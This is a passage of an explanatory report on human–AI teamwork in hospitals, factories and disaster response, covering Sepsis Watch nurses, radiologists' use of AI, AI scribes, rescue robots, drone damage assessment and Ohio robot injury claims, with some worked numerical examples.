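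How much a loss of skill matters depends on how often doctors have to work without the AI. If a hospital uses it for every colonoscopy, a drop of six percentage points in unaided detection would affect patients only when the system failed or the AI missed something. If a hospital has it in only some rooms, endoscopists would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients examined in the rooms without it.

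## Observation and interviews: the norms that govern AI at work

A hospital's records may show that a doctor ordered antibiotics an hour after an AI warning. They usually omit that a nurse first read the patient's chart, waited until after a shift change and then phoned the doctor. Researchers learn about such steps through ethnography, which means watching people at work for long periods and talking with them about what they do.

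Ethnographers compare work as planned, which managers describe in procedures and training, with work as done. The two often differ because staff develop work-arounds, unofficial ways to do a job when the procedure doesn't fit. A work-around can add a safety check or remove one, so managers should find out what it does before they ban it.

Researchers observe workers to learn what they commonly do, and interview them to learn what they approve of and how they explain their choices. Workers may follow the rules more closely while someone is watching, and in interviews they may misremember their habits or give the answer their manager would like. Most field studies cover only one or a few workplaces and don't count injuries or deaths. They can still establish that a practice exists and how it works, which is enough to show that a written procedure is incomplete.

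### Nurses who phone doctors with an AI's warnings

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier alert at Duke University Hospital popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Duke learned that software alone would not get doctors' attention, so for its next system, Sepsis Watch, it put a nurse between the software and the doctor.

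Sepsis Watch scored every adult in the emergency department once an hour. Nurses from Duke's rapid response team watched the scores on an iPad in another part of the hospital. When a patient had a high score or already met the criteria for sepsis, a nurse phoned the senior emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat. Duke explicitly barred the nurses from diagnosing or treating sepsis. About one in five patients flagged with a high score had sepsis, so most calls about high scores would interrupt a busy doctor with a false alarm.

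The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish studied the project from its early stages. Elish (2018) reports about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, and Sendak and colleagues later reported a total of 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The fieldwork showed that nurses had added a step the designers had not planned. They read the patient's full record before phoning the doctor so that they could answer the doctor's questions.

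For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020), Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. Nurses said they grouped several patients from one area into a single call and avoided phoning just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, and some mentioned a detail from the record to show they had looked at the case. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules and asked doctors how they were to gauge their mood.

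Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins call this "repair work". In their account, summarised in Data & Society's *Repairing Innovation*, the new system disrupted established relationships, and the nurses did most of the work of repairing them, much of it hidden and undervalued. Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, explains that the calls reversed the usual hierarchy, because nurses were now suggesting possible diagnoses to senior doctors for patients the nurses had never seen.

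The unplanned reading of records probably made the calls more useful, because it gave the nurses information the model lacked. Sandhu and colleagues list laboratory results, vital signs, medicines and earlier illnesses among the model's inputs, but not the notes that emergency staff write. One nurse said those notes were the biggest thing she looked for.

Nurses who felt uneasy about calling doctors with little information also sometimes waited for more to appear in the record, even though the model already predicted well in a patient's first hour. Waiting may have prevented some false alarms, but it also used up part of the time that an early warning is meant to provide. Duke could measure the delay by comparing the time of each warning with the times of the call and the first antibiotic.

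#### When the doctor disagrees

The nurses' diplomacy got doctors to listen to warnings, but the nurses didn't challenge the doctors' answers. "I don't try to argue with them. They are the physician," one nurse told Sandhu and colleagues. Her deference was reasonable, since the doctor had seen the patient and she hadn't. Another nurse said it would be hard to press for antibiotics with doctors who didn't know her. The call was therefore unlikely to correct the mistake if a doctor wrongly dismissed a warning. In the simulated intensive care teams, the better teams tended to voice doubts after consulting the AI, but those clinicians were together at the bedside.

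Doctors complained that the calls interrupted them and often contained nothing new. One said they got a call an hour after every blood culture they ordered. Even so, doctors said they were less likely to ignore a person than a pop-up. The interviews later led Duke to drop the requirement to call about patients whose doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

Some doctors who distrusted a warning still reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner, so they relied on the warning without trusting it. One imagined "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and waiting to phone, and thought this made the department more vigilant. A doctor who feels watched may treat sepsis faster, however accurate the model is. According to Royer, hospital managers believed that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care, but Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses'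 calls had simply kept sepsis on doctors' minds.

Several of the people who reported on Sepsis Watch had also built it, and four of the 15 clinicians whom Sandhu and colleagues interviewed had helped to design it. This could make the accounts too favourable, although the doctors criticised the system freely and Elish's research had independent funding. There is good evidence that nurses did this extra work, but only weak evidence on whether patients lived longer because of it.

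### Radiologists who look again and radiologists who don't

At Duke, one person read the AI's output and another made the decision, but radiologists do both, so nobody phones them if they ignore a result. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent ten months and more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in a large American teaching hospital. They recorded over 1,000 diagnoses in three departments, each using a different AI tool. None of the tools explained its results.

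In all three departments, radiologists made their own judgement before they looked at the AI's result. The AI's result differed from theirs in most of the cases the researchers observed.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | CT scans, with many thin slices and adjustable views | Mammograms, sometimes with ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
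| Workload | Heavy | Over 100 patients a day, under three minutes each on average | Seven or eight a day, among 40 to 50 other cases |
| Usual response when the AI disagreed | Examined the marked area again and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked at the same X-ray again and rarely changed the answer |

The lung specialists checked each of the AI's marks by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. This let them find out what was at a marked spot, although they could not find out why the AI had marked it. One of them saw that the AI had marked three places he had not flagged. After checking, he rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another put a case aside when the AI was out of service, and only reluctantly wrote the report without it.

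The breast specialists had an even heavier workload, and years of experience with marks on harmless tissue. If looking properly at the AI's marks took an extra 30 seconds per patient, 100 patients would add 50 minutes to the day. One radiologist said of the AI's results, "I blow so many things off." Another said that if she was worried about an area, she couldn't cancel a biopsy because the AI had classified it as normal. In terms of the ward example, these radiologists dropped none of their own concerns and accepted almost none of the AI's marks, so the team performed much like a radiologist alone.

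In published tests, the bone-age tool had agreed with specialists in over 95% of cases on whether a child's development was normal. At this hospital it gave a different age from the radiologists in most cases, which is consistent with those tests because a child can seem several months older or younger and still be in the normal range. But the tool reported ages such as "11 years 8 months", while the radiologists compared X-rays with a book that has one picture for each year. They had no way to justify a figure that precise, and some doubted themselves as well as the tool.

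These observations complicate the advice to have people judge before they see the AI's results. Judging first kept the radiologists' opinions independent, but in two departments it did little to make them use the AI's opinion. Researchers could not have learned from a log of clicks who used it, because everyone opened the AI's results.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists engage with an opaque AI when it reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when their images give them something more to examine. The three departments differed in all three respects, so the study can't show which mattered most. It also can't show that the lung specialists became more accurate, because the researchers had no long-term results for the patients. The breast specialists may have been right to dismiss most of the AI's marks. A hospital could learn more by giving some breast radiologists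 extra time for marked cases and tracking what happens to the patients.

### AI scribes and the value of visible mistakes

Many hospitals now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the clinical note. In a study of psychiatrists' views of these tools, one participant welcomed their mistakes. "It's a good thing that it does not work 100% accurately," the psychiatrist said, because after ten or twenty perfect sessions people would rely on it too much.

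The remark comes from Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*. They held one group discussion with eight psychiatrists in Dubai and another with four actors who had played the patients. The psychiatrists had just used a scribe for the first time, so the remark is a prediction about habits they had not yet had time to form. But it fits the finding that inspectors sometimes work harder to make up for a poor partner.

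Mistakes can keep people alert only if people notice them. One note recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't, an error that a psychiatrist who had been in the room could easily catch. Other errors look like competent work. When a psychiatrist asked a patient about hearing voices, the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". That was a fair translation, but the same phrase could appear in a note when nobody had asked the question. Bokhari and colleagues cite research in which clinicians checked nearly 13,000 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in about 1.5%. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 40-sentence note would have a 45% chance of containing at least one invention. A doctor who has caught an obvious error may feel that the note is now safe to sign.

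The discussions also revealed that one psychiatrist had started describing the patient's movements aloud, saying "I can see that you're fidgeting", so that the scribe would record them. This makes the note more complete, but a real patient might find it unsettling. When the researchers asked who had sought permission to record, only two of the eight psychiatrists said they had. Asking was evidently not yet automatic, though psychiatrists may ask more often on a ward than in a simulation with actors.

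### A colleague to some, equipment to others

In factories, misreading a signal can cause immediate injury. For *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, Sauppé and Mutlu (2015) did an ethnographic field study of people who worked beside collaborative robots. The workers related to the robot as a social being and used its cues to understand what it was doing. The researchers observed that these cues were critical for workers to feel safe near it.

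Part of the research took place at Steelcase, a furniture maker that was trying out a two-armed robot called Baxter. Control Design's *Researchers Study How to Make Robots More Like Your Co-Workers* reports that managers there tended to see Baxter as part of the automation, while some line workers spoke of it almost as another person.

This difference could affect safety. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue that people judge what an AI should do partly by the social role it fills, just as they expect different things from a boss, a friend and a stranger. They write mainly about conversational AI, but the idea extends easily to robots. Workers expect a colleague, but not a conveyor belt, to notice them and hold back. Baxter's screen displays a pair of eyes, and a worker who sees the eyes pointed at them might assume that the robot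 has seen them. A manager who thinks of Baxter as equipment may overlook that mistake when planning the training. To learn whether the cues prevent collisions or only make workers feel safe, researchers would have to record how close people come to the arm when a cue is missing or wrong.

Norms matter more around collaborative robots because the norms partly replace a fence. *Robots as a Place for Socializing* (2022) explains that these robots move with less speed and force, so factories can remove the barriers around them. Without a fence to keep people out, safe distance depends on the robot's settings and on what everyone nearby treats as normal. The study looks beyond the robot's operator to the social life around the machine, which is useful because a colleague who stops to chat may be standing within reach of an arm that nobody has trained them to work with.

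Production pressure can change what counts as normal. If a robot stops for 20 seconds whenever someone comes too close, and this happens 60 times in a shift, the line loses 20 minutes. If the supervisor praises crews that meet their target and never asks how, workers may learn to reach in where the sensor doesn't see them, or persuade a technician to shrink the protected zone. Everyone could still say in an interview that bypassing a safeguard is wrong, so an observer would have to count the stops on busy and quiet shifts, and find out who changes the settings and who knows about it. A pilot project such as the one at Steelcase is a poor place to look for this, because managers are usually more patient with a new machine than with an ordinary line that has fallen behind.

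### Who may question the system or stop it

An AI alert can quickly become an order. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, describes an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with very low blood pressure and triggered a sepsis alert. The protocol called for fluids through a drip, and the nurse in charge told Hart to start them. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, which meant her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. He objected, and when the nurse in charge insisted because of the alert, he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead.

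The alert may have been right, since a patient with failing kidneys can also have sepsis. The danger came from treating every alert the same way. Hart knew something important and was willing to defy a superior, but he was also lucky that a doctor was within earshot. Instead of relying on luck, a hospital could adopt a rule that any nurse may pause the protocol until a doctor has seen the patient. This is one nurse's account, the hospital would not comment on the case, and a single case can't show how often such conflicts happen or how they usually end.

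Staff may also want to question a system before it arrives. At UC Davis Health in California, Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion about BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that tracks vital signs. She told Scientific American that managers had few clear answers and saw the nurses who asked as resistant to technology. The nurses had no right to stop the rollout, and Beebe says the alerts often led to nothing useful. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year, saying the alerts had no clear advantage over its existing monitors.

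At another Californian hospital, the intensive care nurse Elven Mitchell estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet policy requires staff to check every one. That share is low compared with most sepsis alerts. Mitchell complains that checking takes time from patients staff already know are in danger, and nurses on the ward have no authority to put those patients first.

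Duke gave staff more ways to object. Sendak and colleagues describe a one-page sheet for clinicians that advises stopping use of the model if staff raise concerns about how it is used or if its performance gets worse. A committee of doctors, nurses and managers met monthly to hear complaints, and the clinical team discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets. These measures applied to the system as a whole and did not help a nurse who thought a doctor was wrong about one patient that night. A factory has the same gap if workers can report a robot to a safety committee but expect trouble for pressing the stop button mid-order.

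Hospitals can also give staff a say by letting them design the tool. A wound-care nurse at Mount Sinai in New York proposed an AI system that predicts which patients will get bedsores. The hospital says many staff use it, partly because she trains her colleagues. Clinicians at Johns Hopkins likewise said recommendations from colleagues helped them trust TREWS.

### Approval and blame

Field studies suggest that people think about blame when they use AI, but rarely show how much it changes what they do. At Duke, one nurse recalled that doctors had at first asked whether the calls were a "lawsuit type of thing". The doctors feared being sued if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. A radiologist told Lebovitz and colleagues that "you're still responsible" whatever the AI finds. To isolate the effect of such judgements, researchers describe the same case to different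 people and change only AI's role.

In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Yang and colleagues asked practising clinicians to rate a fictional doctor. They rated the doctor as less skilled when the doctor relied on generative AI than when the doctor used none. Using AI only to check a decision reduced this penalty but did not eliminate it. Clinicians who expect this reaction have a reason to avoid a useful system or to use it without telling anyone. Hidden use is a safety problem because colleagues can't question advice they don't know about.

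Jurors seem to push radiologists the other way, toward acting on the AI's findings. In the 2025 *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Jurors sided with the patient more often if the radiologist had disagreed with an AI that detected the problem than if the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI was wrong made some of them more lenient toward the radiologist. A radiologist who knows this may order extra tests whenever the AI marks something, even when experience suggests the mark is false.

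As in the ward example, concern about blame can influence a decision more than accuracy does. About one in five high-risk patients in Sepsis Watch had sepsis. A doctor who couldn't tell which ones had it and cared only about avoiding blame would therefore treat them only if missing a case brought more than four times as much blame as treating a patient unnecessarily.

| Blame for a missed case | Blame for unnecessary treatment | What the doctor does |
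|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | Doesn't treat |
| 5, because the AI's warning is on record | 1 | Treats |
| 5, because the AI's warning is on record | 2, because colleagues look down on following an AI | Doesn't treat |

The patient, the model and its accuracy are the same in every row. Whether treatment is the right choice depends on how much harm each mistake does, and blame could match that harm only by coincidence. Real doctors also care about their patients and usually have more information than the score, so blame should affect their decisions most in borderline cases.

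Both experiments measured judgements of invented cases. Clinicians may be kinder to a colleague they know, and real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. The experiments also tested different groups on different situations, so they don't show which pressure is stronger on a particular ward. That probably depends on whether a doctor worries more about what colleagues will think or about a possible lawsuit.

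Jurors may also misjudge a doctor who overrules an AI because cases reach court only after a patient has been harmed. They never see the many patients for whom the doctor was right to dismiss the warning. Hospital managers make the same mistake if they review dismissed warnings only when something has gone wrong. If they reviewed a random sample, they could tell a doctor who often ignores good warnings from one who was unlucky once, and they would have figures to show a jury.

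## Search and rescue: field reports and exercises

A hospital can learn from a random sample of dismissed warnings because it has plenty of them and usually finds out what happened to the patients. A rescue service has fewer cases, and if a search fails, the crew may never learn whether the missing person was somewhere they had already checked.

Nurses and factory workers mostly know their colleagues and their building, but rescuers may meet for the first time at a collapsed building where nobody knows which parts are stable, and radio and internet connections may be down. A false lead usually delays a crew a little, whereas a missed victim may die. This favours software that marks many doubtful places, as long as checking them doesn't delay the crew too much.

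### Robots at the World Trade Center

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, rescuers sent small robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center. According to *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004), the robots routinely went 5 to 20 metres into the pile, while a camera on a pole reached about two metres. The robots could enter gaps too small for a person or a dog, and places that were on fire or likely to collapse. They found many sets of human remains but no survivors.

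People drove all of these robots by remote control, and the robots had little AI. The evidence is therefore about how people understand a place through a camera, with little about how they decide whether to believe a computer's advice.

Murphy writes that the robots performed all their tasks well and that the rescue community accepted them. She belonged to the centre that directed their use, so this is an insider's judgement. No survivors were found, but there may have been none within reach, so this doesn't contradict her. For the same reason, we can't use the operation to estimate how often a crew with a robot would miss someone.

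Casper and Murphy (2003) later analysed the data from the site in *Human-robot interactions during the robot-assisted urban search and rescue response*. It was the first study of how people and robots worked together in a real rescue, and it produced 17 findings, including some on the skills that people and robots showed or needed. Researchers could hardly have withheld robots from part of the site to create a comparison group, so they had to work with the data the response had produced.

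In an exercise, as in ASIST's simulated rescue, the organisers know where the victims are and can count the ones a team misses. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, analysed what five robot operators said during a disaster training exercise. The operators struggled to keep track of where the robot was and what its camera was showing, so they asked teammates for help. They talked mainly about how the robot's view fitted with what they already knew, and about where to search next. For example, an operator might see only a slab and a dark gap, while a teammate who has studied the floor plan recognises that the gap leads to a stairwell.

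Burke concludes that searching with a robot takes a team, and that crews need a new shared mental model of how to do it. Five operators are enough to show what kind of help people ask for, but too few to estimate how much talking improves the chance of finding a victim. Operators who talk more usefully might also search better because they are more skilled. An exercise could separate the effect of talking from that of skill by randomly giving some operators a teammate at the screen, hiding the victims in the same places for everyone and counting how many each operator finds.

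A test of a rescue robot should count what its human teammates could have done elsewhere. Burke, Murphy and colleagues argue in *Task Performance Metrics in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers should measure the whole work system, including the robot's effects on people's performance. If a robot finds one victim but occupies three rescuers who would otherwise have found two between them, the rescue service finds one fewer victim by using it.

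### Robots in damaged Italian churches

More than a decade after the World Trade Center response, Bartlett and Cooke (2015), in *Human-robot teaming in urban search and rescue*, still described urban rescue robots as little more than remotely controlled cameras. The European research project TRADR worked with fire services to make ground robots and drones more useful. Devineaux (2017), in *robots to the rescue in post disaster recovery*, describes an exercise at an Italian fire brigade's training centre in which people remotely controlled robots exploring a simulated accident site. The robots could also make 3D digital maps.

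TRADR used its robots after an earthquake struck the Italian town of Amatrice on 24 August 2016. CORDIS's *EU project successfully deploys robots following Italy earthquake* reports that the Italian authorities asked the project for help. The team came from several universities, research institutes and a company, and worked under a fire service officer. According to Robohub's *human robot disaster response team successfully deployed robots in earthquake damaged monuments*, the team reached the site within 48 hours of the request.

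The fire service wanted three-dimensional models of two partly collapsed churches that needed propping up. TRADR says it deployed two ground robots and three drones on 1 September. Two operators, each with a colleague supporting them, drove the ground robots into one of the churches. The operators couldn't see the robots directly, so in tight spaces they used one robot's camera to watch the other.

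The software helped build the models, but people chose where the robots went and the fire service decided what to do with the results. The robots probably made the work safer by going where falling masonry could have hit a firefighter. To measure that benefit, researchers would need to know whether the models replaced visits by people or came before them.

The team was also working a week after the earthquake, to protect buildings. This was a good test of whether a newly assembled team could cooperate, but it didn't show whether robots help find survivors in the first hours. *The Current State and Future Outlook of Rescue Robotics*, a survey, warns that research robots may not be robust, fast, versatile or easy enough to use for rescue work. Specialists can make up for some of these problems at one church, but a fire service can't bring a research team to every collapsed house.

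### Drone pictures after two hurricanes

After Hurricanes Debby and Helene struck Florida in August and September 2024, state drone crews photographed damaged areas. A team from Texas A&M University used AI to label the buildings in the pictures by how badly they were damaged. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025) describe this in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* as the first operational use of such a system with drone pictures. Managers could use the labels to decide where to send help, but the system did not look for victims.

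Crews at recent disasters had delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of pictures a day, more than experts at the scene could interpret. At Hurricanes Debby and Helene, the AI assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes in total. But *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pictures took about a day after each flight to reach the researchers who ran the AI. Even an instant AI would therefore have shortened the wait for results by only about 1%.

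The crews had limited internet connections and put other work ahead of sending pictures. During Helene, someone carried one map to the emergency managers by hand, so the researchers could not run the AI on it until the drone crews had left.

#### A failure that the researchers caught

At Dekle Beach, the crew reduced the quality of another map to send it sooner. Each pixel covered about 25 centimetres of ground, much more than in the pictures used to train the AI. The researchers judged the AI's labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the AI on the full-quality map, 82.6% of the labels changed.

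The building outlines caused another problem because they came from existing maps and did not always line up with the new pictures, so the AI could assess a patch of lawn as part of a house. After the researchers corrected the outlines by hand, 39.1% of the labels changed, which matches 18 of the 46 buildings whose outlines they corrected. In their paper on rapid assessments, Manzini and colleagues describe this as a loss of performance, but the figure measures disagreement between two sets of AI labels, and only inspections on the ground could show how many were wrong.

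The 415 buildings appear to include the 46 at Dekle Beach, because the reported amount of data covers both Helene maps. If so, emergency managers received labels for at most 369 buildings during the response.

The researchers stopped the bad labels by inspecting all the AI's output before delivering it. They acknowledge that future users can't depend on having a research team. Without one, an emergency manager would have to recognise a bad set of labels, and the format could make that harder. The researchers first sent map files, but the one mapping specialist at an operations centre was soon overloaded. They then added spreadsheets and documents with street addresses, which anyone could open, but someone who reads only the spreadsheet can't see that the picture behind a label was blurred.

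Manzini and colleagues tested the AI on earlier disasters that were not in its training data. Its macro F1 score was 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. This score averages performance across the five damage levels, counts both missed buildings and wrong labels, and has a maximum of 1. The AI was useful but made many mistakes. The researchers did not measure how many damaged buildings it missed after Debby and Helene, and they say that meaningful measures of the system's impact are still lacking.

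The researchers trained 91 practitioners from 57 agencies on the system. The practitioners asked only one question about how well the AI had performed in tests, and cared more about whether its output would fit into their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the next hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no. Those who answered may have been the most interested.

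This preference is partly reasonable, since even perfect labels are useless if nobody can open the file. But practitioners need to know when the AI fails so they can judge how much to trust it, and here they relied on the researchers to identify those failures.

#### Roads marked clear

The researchers also used AI to mark blocked and damaged roads after both hurricanes. According to *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025), practitioners immediately inspected places the AI had marked as damaged to see whether their vehicles could get through. They largely ignored the "clear" labels, which covered most roads.

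They therefore found false alarms much easier to tolerate than missed damage. A false alarm led someone to look at the picture, while a fallen tree on a road labelled "clear" might go unnoticed until a vehicle reached it. The danger depends on what "ignored" means. A driver who disregards the label will still watch for trees, but one who is reassured by the lack of a warning may not. Researchers could distinguish these reactions by recording whether crews change their routes or their driving when they have the AI's map.

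Practitioners also distrusted the output when the lines marking roads did not match the roads in the picture. This was sensible, because misalignment did cause errors. But even with the lines in the right place, the AI's F1 score was only 0.393, compared with 0.215 for guessing, so a map that looked correct could still contain many mistakes.

The level of accuracy practitioners needed varied with the situation. They accepted more errors if the output came early, when they had little other information. The AI could process about three square miles of pictures in five minutes on a desktop computer that a drone crew could take with them. The crew could then send a short list of damaged places instead of gigabytes of pictures, but they would also have to check the results, and they may have less time and expertise than the researchers.

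### Searching a mountain from pictures

In the search on Monviso, the drones took 2,600 pictures covering 183 hectares, according to ExplorersWeb. The software analysed them in an afternoon, while a person spending 30 seconds on each picture would have needed almost 22 hours. NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* reports that the software gave rescuers a list of "suspicious spots" to check, and that rain and fog delayed the operation.

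The software examined the pictures after the drone had flown, and people chose where to search and which marks to follow up. Fox News described the search as the work of an "artificial intelligence-powered drone", which could give the impression that the drone recognised the climber in flight.

The search shows that software can find a small object that people might have taken days to find, but not how often it would do so. The climber's red helmet stood out against the mountain, and a grey jacket might not have. A rescue service could learn more by placing clothes of several colours on a slope, some partly hidden, and counting how many the software marks and how many the crew recognises.

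Drones can help without any AI. In November 2026, Giornale di Brescia's *Invece di due ore, dieci minuti* reported that 12 more Italian mountain rescuers had qualified as drone pilots. Simone Lazzarini, who heads a regional drone unit, says a route that takes a ground team two hours can take a drone ten minutes. With thermal cameras and powerful zoom lenses, the pilots can inspect the bottom of a ravine without lowering anyone into it.

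Those ten minutes are only the drone's flying time. A ground team may still need two hours to reach the victim, though a drone can bring a radio, a first-aid kit or a thermal blanket in the meantime. In thick vegetation, drones can supplement ground teams but not replace them. Dense forest is also a challenge for the autonomous drones described in *Dron autonomi 'licik' kesan orang hilang dalam hutan* (Awaludin, 2026), a Malaysian newspaper article about finding people lost in forests. Tests of these drones should include people under dense trees, since a drone that finds everyone in clearings might still miss most people who are lost.

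### How many false detections can a crew check?

An example with invented numbers shows when an AI's marks save time. Suppose a drone has taken 1,200 pictures, and the victim is visible in one. A reviewer needs 30 seconds per picture and always recognises the victim. Going through all the pictures takes ten hours, so the reviewer finds the victim after five hours on average.

The AI marks the victim 80% of the time, and also marks *F* places where there is nobody. The crew checks the marks first, in random order. Each check takes ten minutes because the drone has to fly back. If none of the marks is the victim, the reviewer starts on the 1,200 pictures.

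When the AI has marked the victim, the crew checks half of the false marks on average before reaching the right one. When it hasn't, they check all the false marks and then need an average of 300 minutes for the pictures:

average minutes = 0.8 × 10 × (*F*/2 + 1) + 0.2 × (10*F* + 300) = 68 + 6*F*

Each false mark therefore adds six minutes on average. The AI saves time overall with up to 38 false marks and adds time beyond that.

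| Search | Average time to find the victim | Found within 5 hours | Found within 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 hours | 50% | 100% |
| AI with 10 false marks | 2 hours 8 minutes | 87% | 97% |
| AI with 38 false marks | 4 hours 56 minutes | 62% | 87% |
| AI with 60 false marks | 7 hours 8 minutes | 39% | 79% |

Whether a crew should check the AI's marks first can depend on how long the victim can survive as well as on the average search time. With 38 false marks, the crew finds the victim about as quickly on average as without AI, but search times vary more. If the victim is badly hurt and can survive only five hours, checking the marks first gives a better chance of finding them in time (62% compared with 50%). If the victim can survive for ten hours, checking the marks first is worse, because a crew whose AI has missed the victim spends more than six hours on false marks before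 opening the first picture.

The limit also depends heavily on how long a check takes. If the crew could dismiss a false mark in one minute by zooming in on the picture, the limit would be 398 false marks. Better cameras might therefore help more than better AI. If each check took ten minutes and the AI marked the victim only half the time, the limit would fall to 19.

With enough people, one can review the pictures while another checks the marks, so a miss by the AI no longer delays the ordinary search. A crew with only one trained person could instead agree in advance to stop checking marks after an hour or two. Without such an agreement, that person may keep checking too long for fear of being blamed if the victim turns out to be in one of the marks they skipped.

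Real reviewers also get tired and miss people, which makes the AI more valuable than in this example, but delays make it less valuable. If the marks arrived a day later, as the damage labels did in Florida, a reviewer who already had the pictures would have finished long before the marks came.

### Why successes are easier to report

In June 2026, police in Port St. Lucie, Florida, found a missing autistic woman before she could enter a body of water, on the first day of testing a new drone programme. *Port St. Lucie's new police drone program locates missing autistic woman* (Sutton, 2026) is good evidence that a drone helped one person, but it can't show how often the programme will succeed, because a first day without a rescue would probably not have made the news.

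Researchers need to know the total number of searches to estimate a success rate. *Disse bruker drone til å finne deg* (Trong-Johansen and Huse, 2026) reports that Red Cross volunteers in Norway took part in almost 1,500 searches with drones in 2025. If the drones had found the missing person in only 5% of them, newspapers could still have reported about 75 successes, more than one a week, and readers would have heard much less about the other searches.

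Failures are also harder to recognise. When a drone search finds nobody, the person may have been somewhere else or hidden under a tree. Or they may have been visible in a picture that the AI didn't mark, or that it marked but the crew dismissed. Nobody can tell which of these happened until the person is found, and by then the crew may have deleted the pictures. Rescue services that need funding and companies that sell drones have little reason to publicise a search that went wrong.

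The Florida reports are a useful exception because the researchers described their own failures in detail. A few flights were enough to show that moving the pictures took much longer than analysing them, and engineers can act on that without knowing how many buildings the AI labelled correctly. The flights are much weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that such systems are "on the verge of being ready for adoption", because nobody has measured whether the labels improved any decision.

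Rescue services could learn more from their failures by keeping the pictures, the AI's marks and a record of who checked each mark and when. If someone later finds the missing person, investigators can check whether the AI or the crew missed the person in the pictures.

A large service could also run a trial in which crews check the AI's marks first in randomly chosen searches and follow the ordinary procedure in the rest. If crews found 20% of people within a set time without AI and 25% with it, researchers would need about 2,200 searches to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate the Norwegian Red Cross conducts searches, that would take about a year and a half.

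## Injury records and incident reports

An injury at work usually leaves a record because the worker sees a doctor and someone has to pay the bill, whereas the cause of a failed search may never be known. Insurance claims, employers' reports and court files contain some of the most direct evidence of harm to people who work with robots and AI. But people write them to get a bill paid, comply with a rule or win a case, so they seldom describe what the injured person expected the machine to do.

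### Twenty years of claims in Ohio

Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, used records from a state insurance scheme that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Most of the team worked for NIOSH, the US government's research institute for workplace safety. They searched the claims for words such as "robot" and "cobot" and found 2,399 possible cases. Three reviewers read the description of each case and concluded that 1,076 involved a robot.

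Most of the injuries were minor, and in 85% of claims the worker missed no more than a week of work. The other 159 claims accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million total cost. The "robot-related" claims also included injuries in which the robot didn't hit anyone. About 58% of claims involved contact with an object or equipment, 21% involved overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts, and 11% involved falls, slips or trips.

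The reviewers classed 815 claims (75.7%) as collaborative. The term describes a shared application, such as assembly or welding, rather than a type of robot, so the figure does not show that robots designed to work safely near people caused most of the injuries.

The reviewers had only descriptions of one to three sentences to work from. In 590 claims (54.8%), they couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage, and they classed only 336 robots as uncaged. So for at least 479 of the 815 "collaborative" claims, nobody has confirmed that the robot worked without a cage. In 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time, so misplaced trust in its movements can hardly explain most of those injuries.

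The reviewers did not record whether the robots used AI, but probably few did. About 87% of the claims involved robots fixed in one place, and only 34 claims involved robots classed as autonomous or automatic. Most of the robots were probably arms that repeated programmed movements. The claims are therefore better evidence about the dangers of working near machines than about AI that learns or gives advice.

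#### Why fewer claims may not mean safer robots

The number of claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that revised robot standards and better technology helped. That is plausible, but they could not calculate an injury rate because they had no reliable employee counts for all employers. They also had no count of robots or of the hours people spent near them.

If the number of robots doubled while claims halved, claims per robot fell by three-quarters. But if factories with half the robots left the state scheme and insured themselves, claims could halve without anyone being safer. Most very large employers already insure themselves. The pandemic also closed many factories in 2020, the last year of the period. Researchers could narrow the explanations by checking whether injuries from other machines fell just as much in the same factories.

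Claims from the service sector rose by a third, from six in 2001 to eight in 2020. Suresh and colleagues say the rise deserves closer attention, but it could easily be due to chance.

Of the service sector's 158 claims, 98 involved temporary agency workers who were hurt while working in manufacturing. Their claims counted as services because their employer was an agency. Adding these 98 to the 808 manufacturing claims raises manufacturing's share of all claims from 75% to 84%.

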